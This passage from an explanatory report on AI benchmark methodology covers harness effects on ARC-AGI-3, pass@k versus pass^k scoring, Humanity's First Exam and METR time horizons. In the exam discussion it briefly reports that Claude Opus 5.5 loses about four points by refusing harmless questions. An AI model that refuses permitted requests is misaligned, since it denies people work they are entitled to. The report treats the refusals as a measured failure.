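| Bare for both | 70 | 30 | 40 |

In the second row, the tester put more effort into one task than the other. The third row shows a harder problem, because the tester treated both tasks alike and still measured a large gap that doesn't exist.

### Step-by-step prompts and the Apple puzzles

An early case comes from *Challenging BIG-Bench Tasks and Whether Chain-of-Thought Can Solve Them* (Suzgun et al., 2022). The paper introduced BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 tasks from the large benchmark BIG-Bench on which earlier models had not beaten the average human rater. OpenAI's Codex model beat the average rater on 5 of the tasks when the examples in its prompt gave only the final answers, and on 17 when they also showed the steps to the answer. Its average rose from 66.4% to 73.5% on the language tasks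 and from 45.9% to 74.4% on the algorithmic ones, such as sorting words, so the original gap of about 20 points between the two kinds of task had come from the prompt.

Current reasoning models write out their steps without being asked, but similar problems persist. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), a team at Apple had models write out every move in puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another. Accuracy fell to zero once the puzzles reached a certain size, and the team interpreted this as a limit on the models' reasoning.

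In his reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Alex Lawsen objected that some of the puzzles needed more text than the models could produce. He also pointed out that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, yet models got zero for not solving them. When he asked models to write a program that prints the Tower of Hanoi moves, instead of listing the moves themselves, they did well. This result is weak evidence of reasoning, because the program is a standard textbook exercise.

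The objection about length holds only for the largest Tower of Hanoi puzzles. Moving n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 15 disks take 32,767. A limit of 64,000 tokens allows fewer than two tokens per move, which is too few to write the moves out. But 8 disks take only 255 moves, which leaves about 250 tokens for each. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela et al., 2025) repeated the tests and found that models still struggled at around 8 disks, though they easily solved river crossings with more than 100 pairs of travellers when the puzzles were solvable. The Tower of Hanoi gap was therefore partly real for the models of early 2025, while the river-crossing gap was spurious.

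### Learning a game without instructions

The best-documented recent case is ARC-AGI-3, a set of game-like puzzles that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. *ARC-AGI-3* describes games played on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. A player can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell, but has to discover the rules and the goal. Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned, so a player who forgets earlier discoveries will struggle.

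The score measures efficiency by comparing the number of actions a player needs for each level with a human baseline. Only moves that affect the game count as actions, so a model can think or run code between moves without penalty.

*Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes how ARC Prize obtained the human baseline. The foundation paid 458 members of the public about $130 each for a 90-minute session in San Francisco, plus $5 for each game they solved, and gave them one attempt at each game. At first, the baseline for a level was the number of actions the second-best player took. The foundation later switched to the median player because one lucky run could set an unreasonable standard. It also raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%, so very efficient play on one level can now make up for inefficient play on another.

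The foundation says humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two participants beat each one. Its figures for the 25 public games add up to 342 attempts and 145 complete solutions, a success rate of 42%. All 10 people who tried one game solved it, while only 2 of 14 solved another. So an average untrained person can't solve all the games, although news reports often describe the result that way. The median number of actions for a level presumably covers only the people who finished it, since the others have no action count.

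Anyone can play the public games, but the foundation verifies scores on a separate, semi-private set. With the same harness, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public set and 7.8% on the semi-private one, so a score on one set is a poor guide to how another system did on the other.

### The model that forgot its own reasoning

In March 2026 the best verified score on the semi-private set was 0.51%, and in July GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.78%. The same model had just solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics, so the contrast seemed to be an extreme case of jaggedness. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called the score "scandalous".

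The foundation had already looked to the models for the cause of such scores. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined the recorded moves and reasoning of two earlier models. According to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*, three patterns of error in the 160 runs explained why both models scored below 1%.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a different problem, which staff found by reading some of GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts. After every move, the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans or insights behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages.

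OpenAI then ran the public games with two settings it uses in its own products. One keeps the reasoning from move to move, and the other, called compaction, summarizes old material instead of deleting it. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

OpenAI also estimated from the foundation's records that the average human tester would score 48% on these games. The model's gap to that average shrank from about 35 points to about 10, so the two settings account for roughly 70% of the original gap. In the original comparison, the human testers could remember their reasoning from earlier moves, but the model could not.

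OpenAI stood to benefit from this result, and it tested only its own model on public games. Its explanation is still convincing, because the harness did lose the model's reasoning and the fix gave the model no advice about the games. The explanation also casts doubt on the earlier diagnosis. The 160 runs may well have contained the three kinds of error, but a model that keeps losing its train of thought will make many errors that look like poor reasoning.

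The same explanation may not apply to Anthropic's models. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* describes a dispute over whether the foundation tested OpenAI's models through an older interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already offered. If it did, the interface caused some of the difference between GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.78% and the 30.16% that Claude Opus 5 scored two weeks later. OpenAI's 38.3%, which the article presents as beating Opus 5's score, doesn't show which model is better, because one score is from the public set and the other is from the semi-private set.

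### GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses

In September the foundation itself tested GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private set with two harnesses. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The other harness, called a provider adapter, preserves the model's reasoning between moves and compacts long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores and total costs for different levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks:

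| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |

The adapter adds 36 points at maximum effort and 60 at medium effort. Reasoning effort changes the score by 24 points in the standard harness and by less than 2 with the adapter. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that the adapter run scored 96.7% even with reasoning effort set to none. A plausible explanation is that a model without its earlier reasoning must reconstruct the game before each move, and does this better with more effort.

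The table also shows that a large budget doesn't guarantee good elicitation, since the most expensive run had the lowest score. Someone who saw only the standard results, including a run that cost nearly $50,000, might reasonably have assumed that they reflected the model's full ability.

Constantin criticizes a widely shared comparison between GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because the first score comes from the adapter and the second from the standard harness. But the article's title goes too far the other way. With the standard harness, the score still rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in two months. Unless the foundation changed that harness in between, those 55 points came from the new model.

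The mixture persists in ARC Prize's *Results* table, which lists 7.78% for GPT-5.6 and 99.95% for GPT-6 in the same column without naming the harness. Readers could easily mistake the table for a record of how fast the models improved.

The foundation's 2026 results, released on 4 December, show similar differences for other companies' models. These are scores from the account by Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, except for Claude Fable 5.2's 97.72%, which comes from the foundation's results table:

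| Model | Standard harness | Other harness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.72% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The results table doesn't list the harness for that score, but the score is too high to have come from the standard harness. Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points in the standard harness and trails it by 2 in the other column. The gap between the highest and lowest of the three models is 31 points in the standard harness and less than 3 in the other column. Some of that narrowing is inevitable because the scores in the other column are so close to the top of the scale.

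These models can learn an unfamiliar game. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels. The standard scores are still meaningful, since they measure how well a model copes when it has to decide for itself what to write down.

### Memory, or the solution strategy?

OpenAI argues that it trains and sells its models with retained reasoning and compaction, so a test without them measures a product that few people use. The foundation wants to compare models on equal terms, and it thinks a custom harness adds its builders' intelligence to the model's.

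Chollet's reply to OpenAI, quoted by The Decoder, settles part of this dispute. He objects to harnesses that developers built for the benchmark or that contain knowledge of its format, but accepts general settings "that are available to all API users". (An API is the interface through which other software uses a model.) He concedes that different settings for different companies create "a potential parity issue", but finds this acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost. The memory settings are fair by this rule because any customer can switch them on.

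The harder cases are harnesses that prescribe a way of working. Several had reached about 99 to 100% on the public games by the end of July, before GPT-6 existed. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists these among others, with scores that their developers reported themselves:

| Harness | What it adds | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tycho | One long conversation per game, and a tested program that imitates the game | 100.0% | $2,986 |
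| Retrodict | A log of every frame, and a rule that any theory must explain the whole log before the agent acts on it | 99.9% | $654 |
| baseline1 | A Python model of the game, which the agent checks and then uses to plan | 99.0% | $400 |
| DreamTeam | Six agents with fixed roles and a shared model of the game | 38.1% | $18,000 |
| OpenClaw | General memory and code tools | 5.2% | $2,912 |

The harnesses ran with different language models at different times, so the table can't show how much each idea helps. OpenClaw's 5.2% does suggest that in May 2026, giving a model memory and the ability to run code was not always enough. Spending more was clearly no substitute for a good method, since DreamTeam cost 45 times as much as baseline1.

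On the same list, Nvidia scored 85.1% with an agent called NOOA. In August its researchers reached 100% with Claude Opus 5 and a custom harness that managed the model's memory and supervised its work, according to SnipVote's *Nvidia just showed that the harness, not the AI model* (2026). SnipVote contrasts this with 30% for the model alone. But 30% is Opus 5's score on the semi-private set, and the article doesn't specify which games Nvidia used, so the two scores may come from different tests.

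Another harness, Schema, also reached about 99%, but its developers reran games with weak results and kept the better score. Strands Agents, whose own agent scored 99.95%, cites research in which keeping the history in a searchable log produced scores similar to those of two specialized harnesses, including Schema, but used only a sixth to a quarter as many tokens. Strands Agents was promoting its own software, but the finding is relevant because a searchable log provides memory without instructions for analysing a game.

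Nobody told the human testers to write a simulator or to check each theory against everything they had seen. An agent that gets these instructions has received part of the solution from a person, even if the instructions contain nothing about any particular game. The scoring rule makes this help especially valuable, because practising in a simulated copy of the game uses no actions.

On the other hand, the model still has to discover the rules of each game, write the simulator and find the winning moves. Schools teach children to test hypotheses, and we still give them credit for what they discover. If a harness provides a general method that works on games its author has never seen, that is much closer to good teaching than to leaking an answer.

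Some help clearly leaks the answer. In an experiment by Bedi (2026), an engineer at the software company Agno, Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 37.33% on the public games by itself and 96.42% after reading manuals that GPT-5.6 had written for those games. The higher score shows that the model could follow a manual, but not that it could learn a game without one.

Trying a new game is the best way to tell whether a harness gives the model a general method or the answer to one particular game. The Decoder reports a test with Duke University in which Claude Opus 4.6, using a hand-crafted harness, scored 97.1% on a familiar game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The harness had supplied the strategy for the familiar game. A harness that supplied only memory would have helped about equally with both.

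The foundation's own competition is a stricter test, because entries must run without internet access and with limited computing power. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry built on an open model that scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard using one graphics processor for nine hours. Its agents saved confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts in files that persisted across conversations. Frieder attributes the result to many design and training choices rather than to any one component.

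More guidance isn't always better. Tufa Labs won the first milestone prize with a light, generic harness that deleted the oldest messages. ARC Prize reports that the team found hand-crafted tools harmful and credited its gains to better base models and the use of images. A system can therefore do well even when old messages are deleted, although GPT-5.6 Sol lost some useful information that way.

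Newer models also seem to need less of this guidance. In the foundation's tests, GPT-6 Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for keeping track of them, though neither of the two harnesses prescribed that method. In July, the developers of Retrodict and baseline1 still had to build something like it into their software, so it counted as outside help for that earlier generation of models.

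### Should a model find the right tool by itself?

One could object that this help hides a real weakness. A capable person with a calculator on the desk will use it without being told to. If a model has the tools it needs and doesn't use them, the low score may be accurate.

Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) argue for this view in *Cognitive Dark Matter*. They asked three leading models of late 2025 to write a web app for practising chess positions in which one move gives checkmate, and ran each model ten times. The models wrote competent code for the board, but most often supplied invalid positions, including one in which White was to move while Black was already in check. In interactive sessions with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, the researchers repeatedly pointed out the failures. The agent kept repeating the strategy that had failed, although it could have checked the positions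 with a chess library it had already imported.

Mineault and colleagues attribute this to poor metacognition (the ability to monitor one's own work and notice one's weaknesses) and low cognitive flexibility. On their account, adding instructions in the harness to check every position would produce a better app but would not fix either deficit.

Their argument is persuasive for the chess app, because the tool was available and the feedback was explicit. But the conclusion is broader than the evidence, which covers one kind of app and models that are now about a year old. Nobody gave the task to human programmers, so the claim that a novice would at least check the positions is plausible but untested.

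The argument doesn't justify the harness that GPT-5.6 Sol played with, because a model can't use reasoning that the software has deleted. GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% is harder to interpret, since the standard harness let it keep notes. It may have been bad at judging what it would need later, which would be a real weakness. But OpenAI trains its models with their reasoning retained, so the situation was also unfamiliar, and people would probably need practice too if they forgot everything except their notes after each move.

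Testers could separate the two explanations by telling the model plainly that its reasoning will disappear and that it should write down every rule it has confirmed. If this brought the score close to 99%, the model could take adequate notes but needed to be told to. If the score barely changed, the problem would be in the notes or in how the model uses them.

A model's failure to use tools unprompted therefore belongs in a capability profile, but under its own heading. If testers count it in the score for chess or puzzle games, readers will conclude that the model lacks knowledge of chess or can't learn rules. People who supervise the model closely can often work around the failure with one sentence of instruction, but someone who leaves an agent alone for a day can't.

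### Giving every domain the same chance

A tester who wants to compare domains should start by fixing several levels of help and using all of them in every domain:

| Level of help | What the model gets | Example from ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | The task and whatever notes the model keeps | The foundation's standard harness |
| Ordinary settings | The memory features that any customer can switch on | The provider adapter |
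| General tools | Code, files or search, without advice on using them | OpenClaw |
| General method | Advice on how to approach tasks of this type | baseline1 |
| Specific knowledge | Facts about the particular test items | Manuals written by GPT-5.6 |

The help needed to close a gap shows what was missing. If ordinary settings close it, most users will never encounter it. If only a general method closes it, the model can carry out the strategy but doesn't come up with it. If only specific knowledge closes it, the gap is real, because the test was supposed to show whether the model could find that knowledge. Comparisons between two domains should give the model the same level of help in both. In July 2026, people were comparing a mathematical discovery a model made with its memory intact to puzzle games the same model played without it.

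The tester then sets a budget for each domain before seeing any results. The budget should state the staff hours for improving prompts and software, the computing cost per item and the number of attempts. The tester should do all the tuning on practice items, then freeze the set-up and run it on new ones. Otherwise the harness may overfit the practice items as badly as the one with which Claude Opus 4.6's score went from 97.1% to 0%.

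Equal budgets are only a starting point, because the same effort can still understate the model's ability more in one area than in another, as in the third row of the invented example. Testers can check for this by doubling the tuning time. If another 40 hours add 1 point in coding and 15 in games, the tester hasn't yet reached the model's full ability in games, and any gap between the two is provisional. Reading a few dozen failed attempts may be quicker, and that is how OpenAI discovered the missing reasoning.

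If a harness has several parts, the tester should add them one at a time. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) is a good example. An earlier version of the agent combined a program that imitates the game, regular simplification of that program and an exact check against past observations, so nobody could tell which mattered. Rodionov therefore built four agents. The first works only with text, and the next three add the program, then the simplification, then the check. All four play the same public games with the same two models, each at two levels of reasoning effort.

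For a fair comparison, people need help that corresponds to the model's, such as paper for notes when the model has a memory file, or the same written advice on strategy. Without human scores at each level of help, a rise in the model's score shows that the help worked but not how much of the gap with people it closed. The human testers for ARC-AGI-3 received the same basic information as the AI, so they are a reasonable comparison for a model with its memory intact. Nobody has published scores for people who received the advice built into Retrodict or baseline1, and some of the 197 unsuccessful human attempts on the public games might have succeeded with it.

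## Scoring best attempts and scoring reliability

Once the set-up is fixed, a tester still has to decide how many times to run each question and how to count the results. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same model may answer the same question correctly on one run and wrongly on another.

### Three ways to count attempts

Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k do. Testers usually run each question n times and count the successes, c. If C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, the estimates for that question are

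pass@1 = c / n

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

To estimate pass@k and pass^k for a question, the tester considers every possible group of k attempts among the n. Pass@k is the share of groups that contain at least one success, and pass^k is the share that contain only successes. The tester then averages each score over all the questions. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) confirms that the pass@k formula is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average over many evaluations. *WRIT* (2026), a study of AI agents, uses the pass^k formula.

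With six attempts and k = 4, the formulas give these results for one question:

| Successes in six attempts | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 83% | 100% | 33% |
| 4 | 67% | 100% | 7% |
| 3 | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 17% | 67% | 0% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Some researchers estimate pass^k with the shortcut (c / n)^k, which appears in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026). It tends to give scores that are too high. For five successes in six attempts and k = 4, it gives 48% instead of 33%. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) used the shortcut to score AI agents that attempted each of 507 business tasks 20 times. GPT-5.2 completed 44 tasks on all 20 runs, or 8.7%, but its published pass^20 is 11.75% because the shortcut gives a task with 19 successes a score of 36% instead of zero.

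Pass@k became popular in tests of code-writing models. Pass^k comes from τ-bench, a 2024 benchmark by Yao, Shinn and colleagues for agents that use software tools while dealing with a user. If an agent fails to change a customer's flight, its success with the same request on another occasion doesn't help that customer.

### Random slips and fixed holes

Two models with the same pass@1 can fail in different ways. Suppose both score 97%. One has a 97% chance of answering any question correctly, independently on each attempt, while the other always answers the same 97 of 100 questions correctly and always fails the other three.

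| | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random slips | 97% | 99.9999% | 88.5% |
| Fixed holes | 97% | 97% | 97% |

For random slips, pass@4 is 1 − 0.03⁴ and pass^4 is 0.97⁴. A wide spread between the two is therefore a sign of random slips, and a narrow one of fixed holes. If a user asks the model with random slips three times and takes the majority answer, accuracy on yes-or-no questions rises from 97% to 99.7%, but asking again doesn't help with a fixed hole.

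Recent tests of agents have found both patterns. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), a set of programming tasks, scores fell by a factor of two to three between pass@3 and pass^3, so many results depended on luck. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth on pass@1, with 58.3%, but second on pass^20, with 46.9%. If it had a 58.3% chance of success on every task, it would almost never have succeeded 20 times in a row. It must have done nearly half the tasks very reliably and been much weaker at the rest.

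*DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on multi-stage data analysis, has an even clearer case. On one group of tasks, GPT-6 Astra's pass^3 equalled its pass@3, so it either succeeded on all three attempts at a task or failed all three. On another group, 11 of 13 agents had a pass^3 of zero, and the benchmark's analysis found that these failures recurred across attempts. The zero scores alone would not show this, since an agent that succeeded on two of three attempts at every task would also get zero.

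Pass^k measures only one aspect of reliability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) also measures whether an agent takes similar steps each time and whether its costs stay steady. An agent that always gets the right answer may still be hard to audit if it takes different steps each time. Unlike pass^k, the study's measure of consistent outcomes gives credit for failing every time as well as for succeeding every time. According to *Humanity's First Exam*, the study found that agents' consistency had improved more slowly than their accuracy.

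### Sixteen correct answers in a row

*Humanity's First Exam*, which Google DeepMind published in November 2026, measures reliability on 544 questions that most people can answer in a minute or two. One example is to count how many of the front coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions are grouped into 136 families, each with an original "seed" question and three variants that keep the same logic but change the names, wording or layout. The questions in 79 of the families include images. The researchers ran 18 models six times on every question, without tools.

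Their main score, family pass^4, is the chance that a model answers all four questions in a family correctly on four attempts each, which takes 16 correct answers. They estimate pass^4 for each question from six attempts, multiply the four results and average over the families. If a model always gets three of the questions right and misses the fourth once in six attempts, the family scores 1 × 1 × 1 × 1/3, or 33%, even though 23 of the 24 answers were correct. Family pass@4 requires only one correct answer out of 16.

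These are the scores of the top five models and three others, in per cent:

| Model | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 | Family pass@4 | Family pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 97.9 | 97.5 | 100 | 92.4 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3 | 98.4 | 95.8 | 100 | 86.9 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8 | 97.9 | 95.6 | 100 | 85.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8 | 98.0 | 94.9 | 100 | 83.4 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6 | 97.0 | 93.8 | 100 | 80.5 |
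| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4 | 95.3 | 91.5 | 100 | 73.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2 | 94.2 | 87.8 | 99.3 | 63.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7 | 83.6 | 52.6 | 98.8 | 18.6 |

The top five models get 96 to 98% of single attempts right but average only 85.8% on family pass^4. Much of that drop comes from requiring all 16 attempts to succeed. If each attempt failed independently at these models' average rate of about 3%, all 16 would succeed only 60% of the time. The actual figure is higher because the errors cluster on particular questions. The same requirement widens the gaps between models. Claude Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on pass@1 and by 29.4 points on family pass^4. About 4 of those points come from Opus 5.5 refusing to answer some harmless questions, which the exam counts as failures.

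The researchers conclude that lack of ability rarely explains frontier models' failures on these tasks, since family pass@4 is close to 100%. But a model that always fails three questions in a family still gets full marks on that measure. Scores for single questions are more informative. GPT-6.2 Astra's pass@4 and pass^4 on single questions are only 0.4 points apart, so nearly all of its errors come from about 11 questions that it practically never solves. If those questions are in different families, they are enough to explain its 7.6-point shortfall on family pass^4. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall comes from questions that a model failed on all six attempts, and the other half from occasional failures on other questions.

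For the top 12 models, though, 61 to 85% of the families with any failure had failures on only one of the four questions. In one family about spatial relationships, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question, which had 78 wrong answers in 108 attempts, while the other three questions together had only 11. A model that lacked the general skill would have failed the other questions too. This question may also simply be harder than the other three, and the researchers didn't give the questions to people to find out.

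About 73% of wrong answers were errors of visual perception, most often misjudging a position or direction, or miscounting objects. An AI judge assigned these causes, and a second one found almost the same share. However, 58% of the questions include images, so even errors that had nothing to do with vision would often have occurred on questions with pictures. The 73% figure also reflects weak models more than strong ones, since the two weakest gave a third of the wrong answers and the top five gave only 9%. But the top five also had trouble with images, averaging 79% on family pass^4 in vision, compared with 96% in mathematics and symbol manipulation.

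Those profiles also depend on the set-up. With little reasoning, Gemini 4 Carbon's family pass^4 was 55% in mathematics and symbol manipulation and 67% in vision. With a lot of reasoning, the scores were 98% and 70%, so vision went from the stronger of the two areas to by far the weaker.

The researchers used adversarial filtering to choose the questions, so these percentages don't estimate how often models fail at ordinary easy tasks. They kept a seed only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts, and a variant only if at least one of seven models failed it. The failures also had to look shocking. Nearly all the models in the final test came out after the researchers had collected the questions, so the filtering didn't target those models' particular mistakes, but it still selected questions that are unusually hard for AI. A random sample of equally simple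 questions would probably produce much higher scores.

### What people would score

The human comparison in *Humanity's First Exam* covers only the seeds. Four people tried each seed, once each, with only pen and paper or a blank scratchpad. They answered 80.3% correctly on the 315 candidate seeds and 90.8% on the 136 in the exam. The second figure is inflated because the researchers discarded every seed that fewer than three of the four had solved. Even so, 12 of the 18 models had a higher pass@1 on the whole exam.

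Nobody has measured people's family pass^4, but we can put an upper limit on it. If people find the variants as easy as the seeds, their average can't be higher than 90.8%, because getting all 16 answers right requires getting each one right. That limit is close to GPT-6.2 Astra's 92.4%. If people's errors were all random slips, their family pass^4 would be only 0.908¹⁶, or 21%. The exam therefore gives no reason to think that these people were more reliable than the best model. They might do better with a reward for accuracy, since many of their mistakes were careless, such as leaving out a letter when listing the capitals in a sentence.

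All four people solved 86 of the 136 seeds, or 63%. This figure measures how often four different people all succeed, so it isn't a human pass^4, which would measure how often the same person succeeds four times.

People are harder to test repeatedly than models because they remember their earlier attempts, while a model in a fresh conversation doesn't. In the ARC-AGI-1 study by LeGris and colleagues, people's success rate rose from 47.8% after one attempt to 64.2% after three. If every attempt had independently had the same chance of success, the rate after three would have been 86%. Many of the failures were therefore on puzzles that a person could not solve at all, so people have persistent gaps too. To measure human consistency, testers could give the same people new variants of a question several weeks apart.

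### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

A time horizon also depends on how much success the tester demands. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the organisation pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, it takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed, a kind of average that a few very slow people affect less. It then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve to its success rate. In simplified form, the curve is

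p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

where t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the value of t at which p is 0.8.

OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*, a forum post relaying METR's results. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% made the horizon more than five times shorter. The two figures imply that b is about 0.81. If the same curve held for very short tasks, GPT-5's 99% horizon would be about 30 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because they would require many more very short tasks and be very sensitive to broken tasks and choices of method.

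A model's 80% horizon is the task length at which its average success rate across tasks is 80%. This doesn't mean it completes every task of that length on four attempts out of five, because the average can combine occasional failures on some tasks with consistent failures on others, in any proportion. METR gives an example from tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. With six runs per task, that means it solved about 67% of the tasks at least once (pass@6) and about 33% every time (pass^6). If it had had a 50% chance of success on each run of every task, the figures would have been 98% and 2%.

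The latest horizons are much longer and less certain. Cotra (2026) notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was this wide because the model could do nearly everything in METR's set of tasks. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks. It added much longer tasks in its update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. If the work week is a 50% horizon and its success curve is as steep as GPT-5's was, the 80% horizon would be about 7 hours.

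The curve may have the wrong shape. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. GPT-5's 80% horizon is in that range, where a small change in the success rate or the threshold can move the horizon a long way. A model's 50% and 80% horizons may therefore be far apart partly because of how the short tasks happen to be distributed.

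METR also counts human and AI failures differently. A failed AI run lowers the AI's success rate, but METR leaves failed human attempts out of the average time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failed human attempts increases the estimated task lengths, which raises the AI systems' horizons by 28 to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend is more trustworthy than the individual horizons.

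### A best attempt here, a consistency score there

Scoring one domain by best attempts and another by consistency can make a model that is equally good at both look far better at one. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Kimi K3 had the highest pass@20, 93.9%, but a pass^20 of only 17.6% from the same runs on the same tasks. If one company tested Kimi K3 on invoices and reported pass@20, while another tested it on refunds and reported pass^20, a reader could easily conclude that it was much better at handling invoices.

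News about AI often mixes the two measures, since one successful proof makes headlines and so does one silly mistake. *Humanity's First Exam* opens by similarly contrasting a gold-medal performance at a programming contest and advances in mathematics with failures at simple tasks. Counting single attempts on both sides makes the contrast look much less strange. GPT-6 Astra answered 96.8% of the simple questions correctly, while a pre-release version solved only 2 of Adamczewski and Bloom's 68 open Erdős problems. The model is far more dependable on the easy questions, as a person would be.

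The same mistake can hide a real gap. If a model has a 40% chance of solving each task in a weak domain and a 90% chance in a strong one, its pass@4 in the weak domain is 87%. Comparing that with its pass@1 of 90% in the strong domain makes the two domains look almost equal.

A fair comparison uses the same measure, with the same k, for both domains and for people. It should also report more than one measure, because pass@k and pass^k may give different rankings. With time horizons, both domains need the same success threshold. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses 80% throughout to compare benchmark tasks with the work that OpenAI's staff give its models. Naam estimates that the best models in September had a horizon of 26.7 hours on benchmark tasks and one 133 times shorter, about 12 minutes, on the staff's work. The threshold can't explain this difference because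 it is the same for both, but the size of the ratio is doubtful because Naam inferred the 26.7 hours from a different index of AI capability.

### Which measure fits which use

Scoring the best attempt is appropriate when someone can easily tell which attempt succeeded. Lean can check a proof, and good tests can check many programs. If a model has a 20% chance of success on each of four independent attempts, a user with a perfect check gets a correct answer 59% of the time, using four times the compute of one attempt. A user without a check has to pick an answer at random, which gives a correct answer 20% of the time.

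For many tasks that call for judgement, checking an answer takes a lot of work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in METR's November tests, models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Even if one design in a hundred were excellent, an expert would have to read them all to find it.

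Developers also use pass@k to judge whether further training might help. If pass@k is much higher than pass@1, the model already produces good solutions some of the time, and further training may make them more frequent. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* cautions that pass@k neither predicts nor limits what the model will achieve after that training.

Consistency matters more when a mistake does damage before anyone can catch it. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* gives the example of an agent that rebooks flights with a 70% success rate. The agent has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts, but only a 34% chance of succeeding all three times. The 34% figure is the relevant one for an agent that works unsupervised.

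Pass^k describes repeats of the same task, however, and many users bring a different task each time. If an agent gets k tasks drawn at random from a large pool, its chance of completing all of them is

(pass@1)^k

whether it suffers from slips or from holes. Both of the models that score 97% would complete four different tasks 88.5% of the time. Someone whose work varies from day to day therefore learns most of what they need from pass@1. For someone who has an agent produce the same report every morning, holes are much better than slips. If the agent can't do the report, they will find out on the first day, but an agent that slips 3% of the time may work perfectly for a month before it sends out a wrong figure.

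## Combining scores: averages, saturated benchmarks and general factors

After counting attempts, testers usually combine the results into one score per benchmark, and often into one score per model. Doing so tends to hide unevenness, as these two invented models show:

| | Law | Mathematics | Charts | Average | Lowest score | Standard deviation |
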